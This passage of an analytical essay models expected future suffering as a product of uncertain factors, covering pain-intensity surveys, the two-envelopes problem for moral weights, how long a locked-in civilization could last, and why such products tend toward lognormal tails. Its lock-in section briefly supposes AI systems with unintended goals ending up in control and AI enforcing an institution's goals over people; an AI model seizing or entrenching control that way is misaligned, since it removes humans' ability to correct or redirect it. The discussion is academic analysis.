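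OPIS ran a larger survey between September 2024 and March 2025, with 485 respondents, many of them recruited through patient groups. The 45 respondents with cluster headaches who gave usable estimates reported an average of 112 days of extreme suffering a year. Alfredo Parra had earlier estimated about one day a year, based on the pain of individual attacks. His estimate left out psychological suffering, such as dread of the next attack, but OPIS also thinks its respondents exaggerated by describing long periods as extreme when only the peaks were. Its own rough calculation gives about 17 days a year for patients who have three hours of severe attacks a day during their bad periods. Estimates of the time spent in extreme suffering therefore differ by a factor of about a hundred even for a single human condition.

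Asking people how they feel at the moment has the opposite problem. Only one of the 485 respondents rated their current physical pain at 10, and that person did not have cluster headaches. People in the middle of an attack are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire.

To multiply by i, a modeler also has to know how many times worse one experience is than another, but a rating from 0 to 10 may show only which is worse. For example, the comparison between thirty days at a rating of 5 and three days at a rating of 10 depends on how ratings relate to intensity. If ratings are proportional to intensity, the thirty days contain five times as much suffering. If a 10 is ten times as bad as a 5, as on the Kip scale, the two periods contain equal amounts. If each point multiplies intensity by ten, as Schmidt described for stings, the three days contain 10,000 times as much. OPIS avoids this calculation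 by treating severe and extreme suffering as separate categories. That is reasonable for choosing which conditions to treat first, but it leaves i unknown.

Some people guess at the ratios directly. One reader of the institute's work, for example, suggested that excruciating pain is a thousand times as bad as disabling pain, disabling pain a hundred times as bad as hurtful pain, and hurtful pain ten times as bad as annoying pain. By these guesses, human pain alone spans six orders of magnitude.

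### Beyond the human range

No one has measured the upper limit of suffering, even in humans. A rating scale only goes as high as the person using it can imagine. OPIS defined a 10 as the worst suffering imaginable, yet people with cluster headaches sometimes rate an attack at 11. Users of 5-MeO-DMT, a powerful psychedelic, told the Qualia Research Institute that a strong dose felt at least a hundred times as intense as ordinary experience. Such reports are hard to verify, but they are a reason not to assume that everyday experience is close to the limit.

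Digital minds might have a different range of intensities from humans. Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* mentions changing a brain so that it no longer gets used to pleasure, or making it much larger. If such changes are possible for pleasure, they may be for suffering too. A digital mind could also have a much narrower range than a human, with only faint good and bad states. Evidence from human pain cannot rule out either possibility. If probability falls slowly enough as intensity rises, as in some power laws, the mean of i is infinite.

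Larger minds also raise the moral question of whether their suffering should count for more. The Reducing Suffering essay considers weighting minds by their number of neurons, by the square of that number, or by an exponential function of it. Under the exponential rule, one person with 0.00001 percent more neurons than everyone else, or about 8,600 extra neurons, would matter more than all other humans combined. The essay favors a weight that rises with brain size but less than proportionally. Any such weight enters the model through i, so the choice of rule can change the total by many orders of magnitude.

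### The two-envelopes problem

Suppose a modeler thinks it equally likely that a digital mind's suffering counts for 0.01 or 100 times as much as a human's. If a year of human suffering is the unit, the expected weight of a year of digital suffering is

0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 100 = 50.005

If the unit is instead a year of digital suffering, a year of human suffering counts for either 100 or 0.01 units, and its expected weight is also 50.005. Although the modeler's beliefs are the same in both calculations, the first makes digital suffering about 50 times as important as human suffering, and the second makes it about one-fiftieth as important.

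The problem takes its name from a puzzle about two envelopes, one of which contains twice as much money as the other. A person holding one envelope might reason that the other is equally likely to contain half or twice as much, so it is worth 1.25 times as much on average. The same reasoning would apply after switching, so the person would have a reason to keep switching forever.

The mathematical reason is that the average of a ratio is not the inverse of the average of the inverted ratio. For any positive quantity X that could have more than one value,

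E(1/X) > 1/E(X)

The two answers differ because large values contribute most to an average, and inverting the ratio changes which possibilities have large values. In the example, they differ by a factor of about 2,500. If the possible weights were 0.0001 and 10,000, the factor would be about 25 million.

The choice of unit can reverse a comparison between futures. Suppose one future contains a billion years of human suffering and another 100 million years of digital suffering. Measured in years of human suffering, the digital future has an expected total of about 5 billion and is five times as bad as the human one. Measured in years of digital suffering, the human future has an expected total of about 50 billion and is 500 times as bad as the digital one.

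The choice of unit also changes the upper tail. With the human unit, the digital future contains either a million or 10 billion years of suffering, and the higher figure contributes 99.99 percent of the mean. With the digital unit, the digital future contains 100 million years for certain, but the human future is uncertain and contains either 10 million or 100 billion. Digital suffering could therefore have a long tail in a factor model simply because the modeler chose a human unit.

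### Uncertainty about facts and uncertainty about values

Whether this problem has a solution depends on what the modeler is uncertain about. The Reducing Suffering essay compares one human with two elephants. Suppose all that matters is the amount of activity in certain pleasure centers of the brain. Researchers have measured one unit of it in the human, and the two elephants together are equally likely to have half a unit or two. The expected total for the elephants is 1.25 units, so creating two happy elephants is better than creating one happy human. There is no paradox, because the unit is the same in both cases.

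Now suppose the modeler knows the facts but is unsure which of two moral views is correct. On one view, two elephants matter half as much as a human, and on the other they matter twice as much. If a human counts for 1 on both views, the elephants again have an expected value of 1.25. But multiplying every value on the first view by 1,000 would not change which actions are best on that view. The human would then have an expected value of 500.5 and the elephants 251, so the human would count for more. The essay concludes that averaging across the two views is arbitrary because no scale is the right one for combining them. This conclusion does not apply to averaging over uncertain facts.

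*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) makes the same point with an example in which one theory measures value in "utils" and another in "micro-utils". The second theory's numbers are a million times larger for the same value, so it has far too much influence on the average unless someone first puts both theories on a common scale, which may not exist.

Uncertainty about digital minds is partly factual and partly moral. How strongly a digital mind feels pain is a factual question, if "strongly" has a definite meaning across such different minds. Whether a larger or more complex mind should count for more is a moral question. A modeler who uses a single probability distribution for i can easily combine the two without noticing.

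### Proposed repairs

*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* proposes using human experience as the unit. It argues that people know directly how bad their own suffering feels, and that this does not change when they learn more about what causes it. Discovering that the human brain has 86 billion neurons rather than 100 billion would not make a headache matter less. Most uncertainty about other minds is then factual uncertainty about how far they have the same kind of experience. The paper compares this to the discovery that ice is a form of water, which revealed that there was more water in the world but did not change the value of a liter.

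Using a digital mind's suffering as the unit would also fail if digital minds might be unable to suffer. The unit might then be zero, and dividing by it would make the expected weight of human suffering infinite or undefined. Holden Karnofsky raised a similar problem about chickens in 2018. If a chicken has an even chance of mattering 1 percent as much as a human and otherwise hardly matters, its expected weight is 0.005 with the human as the unit. Switching the unit to the chicken makes the human's expected weight enormous.

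The proposal acknowledges that the human unit has limits. People may be unsure how to compare different human experiences, such as physical pain and the frustration of a deeply held wish. If each might matter half or twice as much as the other, the same paradox arises within a single human life. The proposal suggests repeating the calculation with each experience as the unit, then combining the results by a method that does not average across units. Intelligent aliens could also use their own suffering as the unit. Humans and aliens might then agree on all the probabilities and still disagree about priorities, with each side giving the other's suffering more weight than the other side does. The proposal's answer is that each side directly knows only its own experience. The same disagreement could arise between humans and digital minds.

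The proposal is most convincing when the modeler has already decided that felt suffering is what matters and is unsure only how much of it a digital mind has. It cannot determine whether to weight minds by size, or whether to count separate conscious processes within one brain as separate sufferers. It also doesn't make the average less sensitive to extreme possibilities. In the example, the expected weight is still about 50, almost entirely because the true weight might be 100.

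Another approach is to scale each moral view so that its worst possible outcome has a value of 0 and its best has a value of 1. In a version of the elephant case where the choice is between sparing one human or two elephants from pain, this makes the two options equal. But the Reducing Suffering essay points out that the best possible outcome might be the best for an existing brain or the best for an enlarged and altered one. Nobody knows the range for digital minds. The approach also cannot apply to a view on which value has no upper or lower limit.

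Other methods reduce the influence of extreme values. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) examines three alternatives to the average. Maximin judges each option by its lowest valuation, a trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme valuations, and the median uses the middle one. For a ratio with a continuous range of possible values, the choice of unit doesn't affect the median method, because inverting the ratio inverts its median. But the median barely responds to extreme possibilities, which people concerned about the worst futures want the model to capture.

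The Reducing Suffering essay favors a moral parliament, in which each moral view acts like a political faction and bargains with the others over how to use resources. This approach avoids the need for a common unit, but it does not produce an expected total. In the example of the two futures, a modeler using it would report that the digital future is a thousandth as bad as the human one on one view and ten times as bad on the other, without combining the figures.

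## How long a locked-in state lasts

The model multiplies the yearly rate of suffering by the duration, T, to get a total. If the civilization in the worked example lasted a trillion years instead of a million, its total would rise from 3 billion years of suffering to 3 × 10^15. Societies have changed constantly so far, so a very large T is plausible only if something could stop them from changing.

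Lock-in is a state of the world's values or institutions that is very hard to reverse. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, describes it as a point after which key aspects of a civilization's future are almost impossible to change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), say a feature of the future is locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. They avoid Ord's definition because it is often unclear who would have to be unable to make the change. For example, beings designed to dislike a change might be able to make it but never want to. By the paper's definition, human extinction is a lock-in event, though it would leave no human civilization to produce suffering.

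MacAskill, in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), accepts the second definition but thinks it makes lock-in a strong case of a more general phenomenon, in which early events can have predictable effects for as long as civilization lasts. *Here Are The Pathways*, a later post by the founder of Formation Research, still uses "lock-in", and applies it to anything that stays stable for centuries or longer. Other writers mean trillions of years, so the word alone leaves T uncertain by ten orders of magnitude.

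### The argument for very long stability

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, would make it feasible to keep an institution's values in force for millions of years and perhaps trillions. Their argument has four main premises:

- An institution could preserve a detailed record of its goals.
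- Error correction could keep that record intact.
- AI systems could carry out the goals and enforce them, without drifting away from them.
- No outside rival would be strong enough to overthrow the institution.

Later generations have to guess what the drafters of a written constitution would have thought about new questions. With AGI, an institution could store emulations of its founders, or AI systems that had learned in detail what the founders wanted, and restart one whenever a hard case came up. But a mind from the distant past would have to learn a great deal before it could judge a changed world, and learning it might alter its judgment. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting many copies, giving them the evidence in different orders, and comparing their answers. This would reveal arbitrary judgments, but it might not settle which answer was faithful to the original goals.

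The premise about error correction is the most secure. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1 percent chance of damage before the next repair, and the institution restores the bit by majority vote. With three copies, the vote goes wrong about once in 3,000 repairs, and with eleven, about once in two billion. This calculation assumes errors are independent, but a meteor could destroy every copy in a building at once, so the institution would also have to keep copies in distant places.

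Carrying out the goals is harder. Nobody has yet solved the alignment problem, which is how to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue the goals their designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of it. The systems would not need to be more capable than humans, and a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods because it could ban competing systems. If the problem proved too hard, they expect that AI systems with unintended goals would end up in control. They do not say whether such a world would be stable, so a failure of alignment would undermine their argument but would not be a reason to expect a short T.

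An AI system that starts with the right goals could still drift from them. Error correction protects stored data, but the system also has to learn, and its values might change even when it processes new information correctly, especially if they are spread across many habits of thought, as human values seem to be. The institution could reset systems often, test them, and let several copies vote on important decisions. Voting removes random drift but doesn't help if the same argument persuades every copy. The institution could guard against that by forbidding the inquiry that leads to the argument, or by halting philosophy and technology altogether. But halting technology too early could prevent the institution from leaving Earth, which would limit T to one or two billion years.

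To prevent revolts, the institution could assign an AI system to watch every person. Finnveden and colleagues note that renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. Natural disasters are a smaller threat. Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century. An AI civilization would be less vulnerable than humans because it could survive without sunlight or crops.

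The last premise partly assumes what a skeptic would question. Finnveden and colleagues assume that an institution already has uncontested military and economic power and argue that it could keep that power, but they do not try to show that such an institution will arise. The only rival they cannot rule out is an alien civilization, although they cite models in which humanity probably won't see one for billions of years.

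They are confident that information could be preserved and disruption prevented, but less certain that AI goals would remain stable. Leaving aside aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. These claims are about what is feasible. Perhaps almost nobody would build an institution whose goals they couldn't later change, or perhaps most people would come to similar values after enough reflection.

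Holden Karnofsky had earlier called lock-in a weak point of his own case for the importance of this century, in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* (2021), because only some informal notes by Riedel supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* supplies much of the missing detail about how stability could work, but little about how likely it is. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that the book confuses two ways in which values might stop changing. An immortal power could take over and forbid deviation, or competition in a stable universe could make the fittest values the most common. Only the first requires a dominant institution. In the second, a source of suffering would last as long as it helped its users compete, even if a government were overthrown.

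### Whether effects wash out

MacAskill is responding to people who think that the effects of present actions, other than preventing extinction, will "wash out" over long periods. He accepts that history has been in flux but compares it to a ball on a roulette wheel, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Rulers have died and been succeeded by people with different values, and inventions, rebellions and foreign powers have upset rulers' plans. MacAskill expects technology to weaken each of these causes of change. Rulers might live indefinitely as digital minds, parents and governments might choose the values of the next generation, and people might edit their own beliefs so that no evidence could change them. Eventually there might be no major inventions left to make.

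Rival countries could create a locked-in state without a world government by signing a treaty and building AI systems to enforce it. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles them first could keep them indefinitely. MacAskill grants that earlier advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, were temporary. His whole argument also depends on AGI arriving and causing very rapid technological progress, which he considers more likely than not. He thinks the events he describes are likely enough to matter, but he is not confident that they will happen.

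### Duration when the yearly risk is constant

A simple model of duration gives a locked-in state the same chance λ of ending every year. For small λ, the probability that the state still exists after t years is close to e^(−λt). Adding up these probabilities over all future years gives the expected duration:

E(T) = ∫ e^(−λt) dt = 1/λ

A risk of one in a thousand per year gives an expected duration of a thousand years. If the state cannot outlast some physical limit H, the sum stops there:

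E(T) = (1 − e^(−λH)) / λ

When λH is large, the limit hardly matters and the expected duration is about 1/λ. When λH is small, the state will probably last until the limit, so the expected duration is about H. The table uses two limits from Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*: 500 million years, after which the brightening Sun might make Earth uninhabitable, and 10^14 years, when the last stars burn out.

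| Yearly risk λ | Expected years, no limit | Limit of 5 × 10^8 years | Limit of 10^14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10^-7 | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| 10^-9 | 1 billion | 390 million | 1 billion |
| 10^-12 | 1 trillion | 500 million | 1 trillion |
| 10^-16 | 10^16 | 500 million | 10^14 |

A modeler who is unsure of λ must average the durations, not the risks. Suppose λ is equally likely to be 10^-3 or 10^-7. The expected duration is half of 1,000 years plus half of 10 million, or about 5 million years. Averaging the two risks first gives a λ of about 5 × 10^-4 and an expected duration of only 2,000 years, which is 2,500 times too short. The average of 1/λ is larger than 1 divided by the average λ. The two-envelopes problem involves the same inequality, but here averaging the durations is correct because a year is the same unit in both cases.

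Averaging the risks first is a mistake because it treats the state as equally fragile forever. A state with a yearly risk of 10^-3 has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000 years. A state that still exists after that time is therefore very probably the stable kind, and its estimated yearly risk falls from 5 × 10^-4 to about 1.5 × 10^-7. Tarsney observes that uncertainty about a constant risk has the same effect as a risk that declines over time.

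The median duration in this example is about 7,200 years, while the mean is 5 million. The mean would still be far above the median if a modeler gave the lower risk a probability of one in a thousand instead of one half, because the lower risk would still contribute 10,000 of the roughly 11,000 expected years. A continuous range of possible risks can even produce durations that follow a power law.

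The risk itself might also fall. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government that is secure for 10 years uses them to make itself secure for the next 20, then 40, and so on. If it has a 90 percent chance of surviving each stage, it has about a 35 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years, which takes ten stages, and a 12 percent chance of lasting 10 million, which takes twenty. If its risk instead stayed at 10 percent per decade, its expected duration would be 95 years. The longer durations depend on the assumption that the odds stay at 90 percent while the stages keep doubling, and no government has yet lasted long enough to test this beyond the first few stages.

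### How long a difference lasts

Tarsney applies the constant-risk model to the effects of an action. He asks whether longtermism, the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future, is still justified when those effects are hard to predict. His example compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programs would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on preventing human extinction would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilization exists a thousand years from now.

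Tarsney calls an event that erases this difference an exogenous nullifying event. One kind destroys the civilization that the money helped to save. The other creates a civilization where there would have been none, for example when another intelligent species evolves on Earth or arrives from space. After either, it no longer matters whether humanity survived the first thousand years. If such events happen at a constant rate r, the probability that the difference still exists after t years is e^(−rt).

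If humanity stays on Earth, the formula with a physical limit applies. Tarsney assumes that spending $1 million raises the probability of survival by 2 × 10^-14, a deliberately low figure, and that civilization produces 6 billion years of healthy life annually. The expected gain is then 0.00012 years of healthy life for each year the difference lasts. The difference would have to last about 83 million years to match the health programs, so r must be below 0.000000012 per year. If humanity settles other stars, r only has to be below 0.000135 per year, because the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. In parts of that model, cutting r tenfold multiplies the expected value by 10,000. In the five-factor equation, making the duration ten times longer multiplies the total by only ten, because R is constant.

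Tarsney is reasonably confident that r is below 10^-2 but sees no clear reason to rule out 10^-20, so the result depends heavily on small credences. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of interstellar settlement and r fixed at 10^-3, preventing extinction is worth about 1/80,000 as much as the health programs. Giving r a one-in-a-thousand chance of being as low as 10^-6 if settlement happens raises that to 47 times as much. Nearly all of that value comes from the one-in-a-million case in which settlement happens and r is that low. Tarsney concludes that longtermism holds up well for people who maximize expected value, but that on some plausible views it depends on minuscule probabilities of enormous payoffs. Someone who ignores such probabilities could reach the opposite conclusion.

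The rate r should not replace λ in a model of total suffering. If one group prevents a cruel regime and another group builds an identical one a century later, the first group has prevented only a century of suffering, even if the second regime lasts a billion years. T should still reflect the regime's full duration, because the century is relevant only to the value of the first group's work.

Tarsney suspects that r is higher for reforms of values or institutions than for preventing extinction, because later generations can more easily undo such reforms or achieve them anyway. MacAskill doubts that extinction differs so much from these reforms, because he thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilization. Tarsney's view better fits the record so far, while MacAskill's depends on technologies that do not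 yet exist.

### What has to last

The suffering a civilization causes can end before the civilization does, either because its ruling values change or because it abandons the harmful practice for some other reason. Suppose that each year the civilization has a 10^-8 chance of ending, a 10^-6 chance of its ruling values changing, and a 10^-4 chance of abandoning the practice for another reason. If these risks are independent and any of the events would end the suffering, the risks add up, and the suffering lasts about 9,900 years on average. Using the civilization's expected lifetime as T would give 100 million years, which is about ten thousand times too long.

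MacAskill cares more about whether values persist than whether a particular regime does, which makes sense for judging the future as a whole. But the duration of suffering may not match either. A dictatorship that designed its citizens to support it would not need repression, so the suffering caused by repression could end while the dictator's values remained in force. Keeping an institution stable could also cause suffering. Finnveden and colleagues warn that constantly resetting and testing AI systems might harm them if they can have experiences. This harm could continue for as long as the institution defended its goals, whatever those goals were.

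Suffering can also outlast the values that produced it if new rulers inherit the same computers and never check what runs on them. If the suffering stops and later returns, T is the number of years in which it occurs, and d and i are averages over only those years.

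## Why a product of uncertain factors tends toward a lognormal distribution

A modeler who has a probability distribution for each of the five factors still has to find the distribution of their product. A standard result in probability theory is that the product of many independent positive factors tends toward a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm approximately follows a normal distribution, or bell curve.

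### From a product to a sum

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors:

log S = log R + log f + log d + log i + log T

These logarithms are to base 10, so log S rises by one whenever S becomes ten times larger. Under certain conditions, the central limit theorem implies that the sum of many independent uncertain quantities is approximately normal, even if the individual quantities are not. If log S is approximately normal, S is approximately lognormal.

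Dice show why sums behave this way. Five dice can total 30 in only one of 7,776 combinations, because every die has to show a six. They can total 17 in 780 combinations, because high and low numbers offset each other in many ways. Similarly, suffering reaches an extreme total only if several factors are far from their usual values in the same direction.

The spread s of a quantity is the standard deviation of its base-10 logarithm. If the factors are independent, their squared spreads add up to the squared spread of the total:

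s² = s_R² + s_f² + s_d² + s_i² + s_T²

Here s is the spread of S, and s_R, s_f and so on are the spreads of the individual factors. Five factors with a spread of 1 each give a total spread of about 2.2 rather than 5, because some factors will be high while others are low.

If every factor is lognormal, the product is exactly lognormal, even with only two factors, so the central limit theorem isn't needed. A factor may be close to lognormal if it results from many successive proportional changes. *SETI and Darwinian Evolution Merged Mathematically* uses this idea to model the number of living species, or of civilizations in the galaxy, as it grows at a fluctuating rate. At any time the number has a lognormal distribution, and its squared spread increases in proportion to the time elapsed. The computing capacity of a civilization might behave similarly. If each century multiplies R by an independent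 factor with a spread of 0.1, R has a spread of 1 after a hundred centuries.

### Whether five factors are enough

The central limit theorem requires many terms that are independent or only weakly dependent. Each term must have a finite variance (the square of its standard deviation), and no single term may account for most of the sum's variance.

Five factors can be enough for a lognormal distribution to approximate the middle of the product's distribution. Suppose the five factors have equally wide ranges on a logarithmic scale, and each is equally likely to lie anywhere in its range. The sum of their logarithms has a 2.2 percent chance of being more than two standard deviations above its mean, compared with 2.3 percent for a normal curve. The chance of being more than three standard deviations above the mean is 0.05 percent, compared with 0.13 percent for a normal curve, so the approximation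 is already poor that far into the tail.

The finite-variance condition rules out a factor that might be zero, so the lognormal can describe only the scenarios in which f is above zero. Independence is also doubtful, because the same values or institutions could influence several factors.

The model may also fail the requirement that no factor dominates. In the earlier example with four possible extents of settlement, the number of digital lives per century has a spread of about 3.3. If R has the same spread and the other four factors each have a spread of 1, R accounts for 73 percent of the variance. The distribution of total suffering then keeps R's four clumps and does not resemble a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

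### Maccone's statistical Drake equation

People who study extraterrestrial life had already faced this problem. In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake proposed estimating N, the number of civilizations in the Milky Way that we could communicate with, as a product of seven factors. In one common version, these are the number of stars, the share of stars with planets, the number of suitable planets per system, the share of those planets that develop life, the share of those that develop intelligence, the share of those that develop communications technology, and the fraction of a planet's lifetime during which a technical civilization exists.

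In *The Statistical Drake Equation*, a paper presented in 2008, Maccone replaced each of the equation's seven numbers with a probability distribution. Maccone then took logarithms and applied the central limit theorem, concluding that N is lognormal.

The United States Defense Intelligence Agency's *An Introduction to the Statistical Drake Equation* (2010) reprints the paper and works through its numerical example. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range, such as 0 to 2 for the number of suitable planets per system. Multiplying the seven average values gives 3,500 civilizations. The lognormal approximation has a median of about 1,740 and a mean of about 4,590, and Maccone presents the higher mean as good news for the search for extraterrestrials.

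The lognormal approximation overestimates the mean. When factors are independent, the mean of their product is exactly the product of their means, which here is 3,500. Maccone also calculated the distribution numerically, without the central limit theorem, and got a mean of 3,500 and a standard deviation of about 3,950, compared with about 11,200 for the lognormal. Maccone nevertheless discarded the numerical results in favor of the lognormal because the two curves looked almost identical above 1,500 civilizations.

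Maccone describes the theorem's conditions as "certainly fulfilled" but does not check them. With the values in the example, the number of suitable planets accounts for 52 percent of the variance of log N. The shares that develop intelligence and communications technology account for another 44 percent between them, so the sum effectively has three terms. The distribution of the logarithm of the number of suitable planets is also lopsided, since the logarithm can fall without limit as the number approaches zero but cannot rise above the logarithm of 2. A normal curve for log N is symmetric, so it gives N a longer upper tail than these assumptions allow.

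Independence alone does not make a product of factors approximately lognormal, although *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) restates Maccone's result as a consequence of treating the factors as independent. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord treated the seven factors as independent but gave the rate at which life arises on a planet a spread of 50 orders of magnitude, because so little is known about how life begins. The share of suitable planets with life is then either close to one or extremely small, and this factor alone accounts for more than 99 percent of the variance of log N. The distribution of log N has two humps, and N has a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32. Sandberg and his colleagues note that seven factors are too few to smooth out one with such a strongly divided distribution. The sentient share f could have a similar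 distribution if experience is either a normal product of complex computation or an extremely rare one.

*A Stationary Drake Equation Distribution as a Balance of Birth-Death Processes* (2021) also corrects Maccone, pointing out that the Drake equation gives an average number of civilizations. The lognormal therefore describes the expected rate at which civilizations appear, while the actual number varies by chance around the average. In a model of suffering, this extra variation is negligible if the total depends on billions of separate minds, but large if it depends on a few rare events. For example, if a product gives an average of 0.01 cruel regimes, nearly every scenario will have none.

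### The mean, the median and the worst scenarios

For a lognormal distribution, the ratio of the mean to the median depends only on the spread:

mean / median = 10^(1.151 s²)

The constant 1.151 is half the natural logarithm of ten. At a spread of 1 the mean is 14 times the median, and at a spread of 2 it is about 40,000 times the median.

The mean is higher than the median because the distribution is symmetric only on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a total 100 times the median and a total one-hundredth of the median are equally far from it. In absolute terms, the high total exceeds the median by 99 times the median's value, while the low total falls short by only 0.99 times that value.

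Sandberg, Drexler and Ord illustrate the difference between the average and the median with an invented example. Nine independent factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, are multiplied to give the probability that intelligent life arises at a star. The product of the nine averages is one in a billion, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars has 100 inhabited systems on average. The median is only about nine, and in 21 percent of simulations the galaxy is empty. They were interested in the low totals, which the average doesn't show. The high totals matter more to someone concerned with future suffering, because they make up most of the average.

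The formulas for how concentrated the suffering is use σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of S. Since the natural logarithm of ten is 2.303, σ = 2.303 s. The worst 1 percent of scenarios hold this share of expected suffering:

share = Φ(σ − 2.326)

Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than x standard deviations above its mean. The worst 1 percent of scenarios begin 2.326 standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale.

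The formula comes from weighting each scenario by the suffering it contains, as in calculating a mean. For a lognormal, this weighting shifts the bell curve of logarithms to the right by σ standard deviations without changing its shape. The boundary of the worst 1 percent does not move, so it is now 2.326 − σ standard deviations above the new center. The share of the shifted curve's area beyond the boundary is Φ(σ − 2.326). For the worst 5 percent, 1.645 replaces 2.326.

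Economists use the same mathematics for incomes. *Bayesian approach to Lorenz curve using time series grouped data* (2019) gives an equivalent formula for a lognormal's Lorenz curve, which plots the share of all income that goes to the poorest part of a population. It also gives the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has nearly all of it. Applied to scenarios instead of people, it is

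G = 2Φ(σ/√2) − 1 = erf(σ/2)

where erf is the error function, a standard function that rises from 0 toward 1 as σ increases. Neither measure depends on the median. If every scenario contained a thousand times more suffering, both would be unchanged.

### The worked example with uncertain factors

The earlier example multiplied single values to get about 3.2 billion years of suffering. Suppose those values are medians, and the factors are independent and lognormal with the spreads in the table. Like the medians, the spreads are illustrative assumptions. A spread of 1 means the factor has about a two-thirds chance of being between one-tenth of its median and ten times its median.

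| Factor | Median | Spread | Squared spread | Share of variance | Mean / median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, operations per year | 10^30 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 14 |
| f, sentient share | 10^-3 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 14 |
| d, suffering density | 3.2 × 10^-24 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 16% | 5.5 |
| i, intensity | 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 9% | 2.6 |
| T, duration in years | 10^6 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 14 |
| S, total suffering in years | 3.2 × 10^9 | 2 | 4 | 100% | 40,000 |

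The median total is still about 3.2 billion years, and 80 percent of scenarios lie between 9 million and 1.2 trillion years. The mean is about 130 trillion years, but only about one scenario in a hundred contains that much suffering, so the mean is a poor guide to what will probably happen.

With a spread of 2, σ is 4.6, and the worst 1 percent of scenarios account for about 99 percent of expected suffering (Φ(2.28)). The worst two scenarios per million account for half of it, and each contains more than 5 × 10^18 years of suffering.

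Near that threshold, R, f and T are typically about 200 times their medians, d is about 30 times its median, and i is about seven times its median. None of these values is very unusual by itself. A factor with a spread of 1 is more than 200 times its median in about one scenario in 94. The total is extreme because all five factors are high at once. The lognormal allows f to exceed one, which is impossible, so the example overstates the highest totals.

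R, f and T each account for a quarter of the variance. Learning the true value of any one of them would reduce the total spread to 1.7 and the ratio of mean to median to about 2,800, while learning the true intensity would reduce them only to 1.9 and about 15,500. This ranking depends entirely on the assumed spreads, and a spread of 1 is modest for R, since futures with the same technology could differ in R by twenty or thirty orders of magnitude. If R had a spread of 3, it would account for 75 percent of the variance, and the mean would be about 65 trillion times the median.

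### How large the spread has to be

Baumann also arrives at a lognormal distribution in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* and uses the Gini coefficient as one test of extreme outcome dominance. A coefficient of at least 0.75 would count as support for this dominance, compared with estimates of 0.61 to 0.68 for global income. Baumann calculates a coefficient of 0.52 for σ = 1 and 0.84 for σ = 2.

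These values of σ refer to natural logarithms, so σ = 2 is a spread of only 0.87 orders of magnitude. The worked example has a spread of 2 orders of magnitude, which puts the mean at 40,000 times the median. Mistaking that spread for σ = 2 would put the mean at only seven times the median.

| Spread s | σ | Mean / median | Gini coefficient | Held by the worst 1% | Worst scenarios that hold half |
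|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.52 | 9% | 16% |
| 0.87 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.84 | 37% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 14 | 0.90 | 49% | 1.1% |
| 1.5 | 3.5 | 390 | 0.99 | 87% | 1 in 3,600 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 40,000 | 0.999 | 99% | 2 in a million |

At σ = 2, which is a spread of about 0.87 orders of magnitude, the hypothesis passes the first of Baumann's tests and fails the other two. The Gini coefficient reaches 0.75 at a spread of 0.71. The worst 1 percent of scenarios hold more than half of expected suffering only if the spread is above 1.01, and the worst 5 percent hold more than 80 percent only if it is above 1.08.

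Baumann is unsure whether expected suffering varies by more than about six orders of magnitude between world states, but even that range could put much of the total in the worst 1 percent of states. If six orders of magnitude cover the middle 95 percent of a lognormal distribution, the standard deviation is 1.53 orders of magnitude and the worst 1 percent account for 88 percent of the total. If they cover the middle 99.7 percent, or three standard deviations on each side of the median, the standard deviation is 1 order of magnitude and the worst 1 percent account for 49 percent.

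Baumann ends with the question of how large σ is. In the lognormal model, fairly small uncertainties in the factors would be enough for the hypothesis to hold. Five independent factors with a spread of 0.5 each, so that each is probably within a factor of about three of its median, give a total spread of 1.12, which passes all three tests. Most of the factors seem more uncertain than that. But some of this uncertainty may be ignorance about facts that are the same in every possible future, and Baumann is mainly interested in differences between world states.

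### Adding and splitting factors

A squared spread cannot be negative, so adding an independent uncertain factor to the product cannot reduce the total spread. A sixth factor with a spread of 1 would raise the total in the worked example from 2 to 2.24 and the ratio of mean to median from 40,000 to 570,000. Even a factor that is usually very small would widen the distribution around the median, although it would lower the median itself.

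Splitting an existing factor can instead narrow the spread of the product. Suppose a modeler divides T, which has a spread of 1, into four smaller factors with equal spreads, choosing their ranges so that the four low ends multiply to the low end for T and the four high ends multiply to the high end. Each smaller factor then has a spread of 0.25. If the modeler treats them as independent, their squared spreads add up to only 0.25, so the spread of T falls to 0.5 even though the modeler has learned nothing new about it. To keep the original spread, each of the four would need a spread of 0.5.

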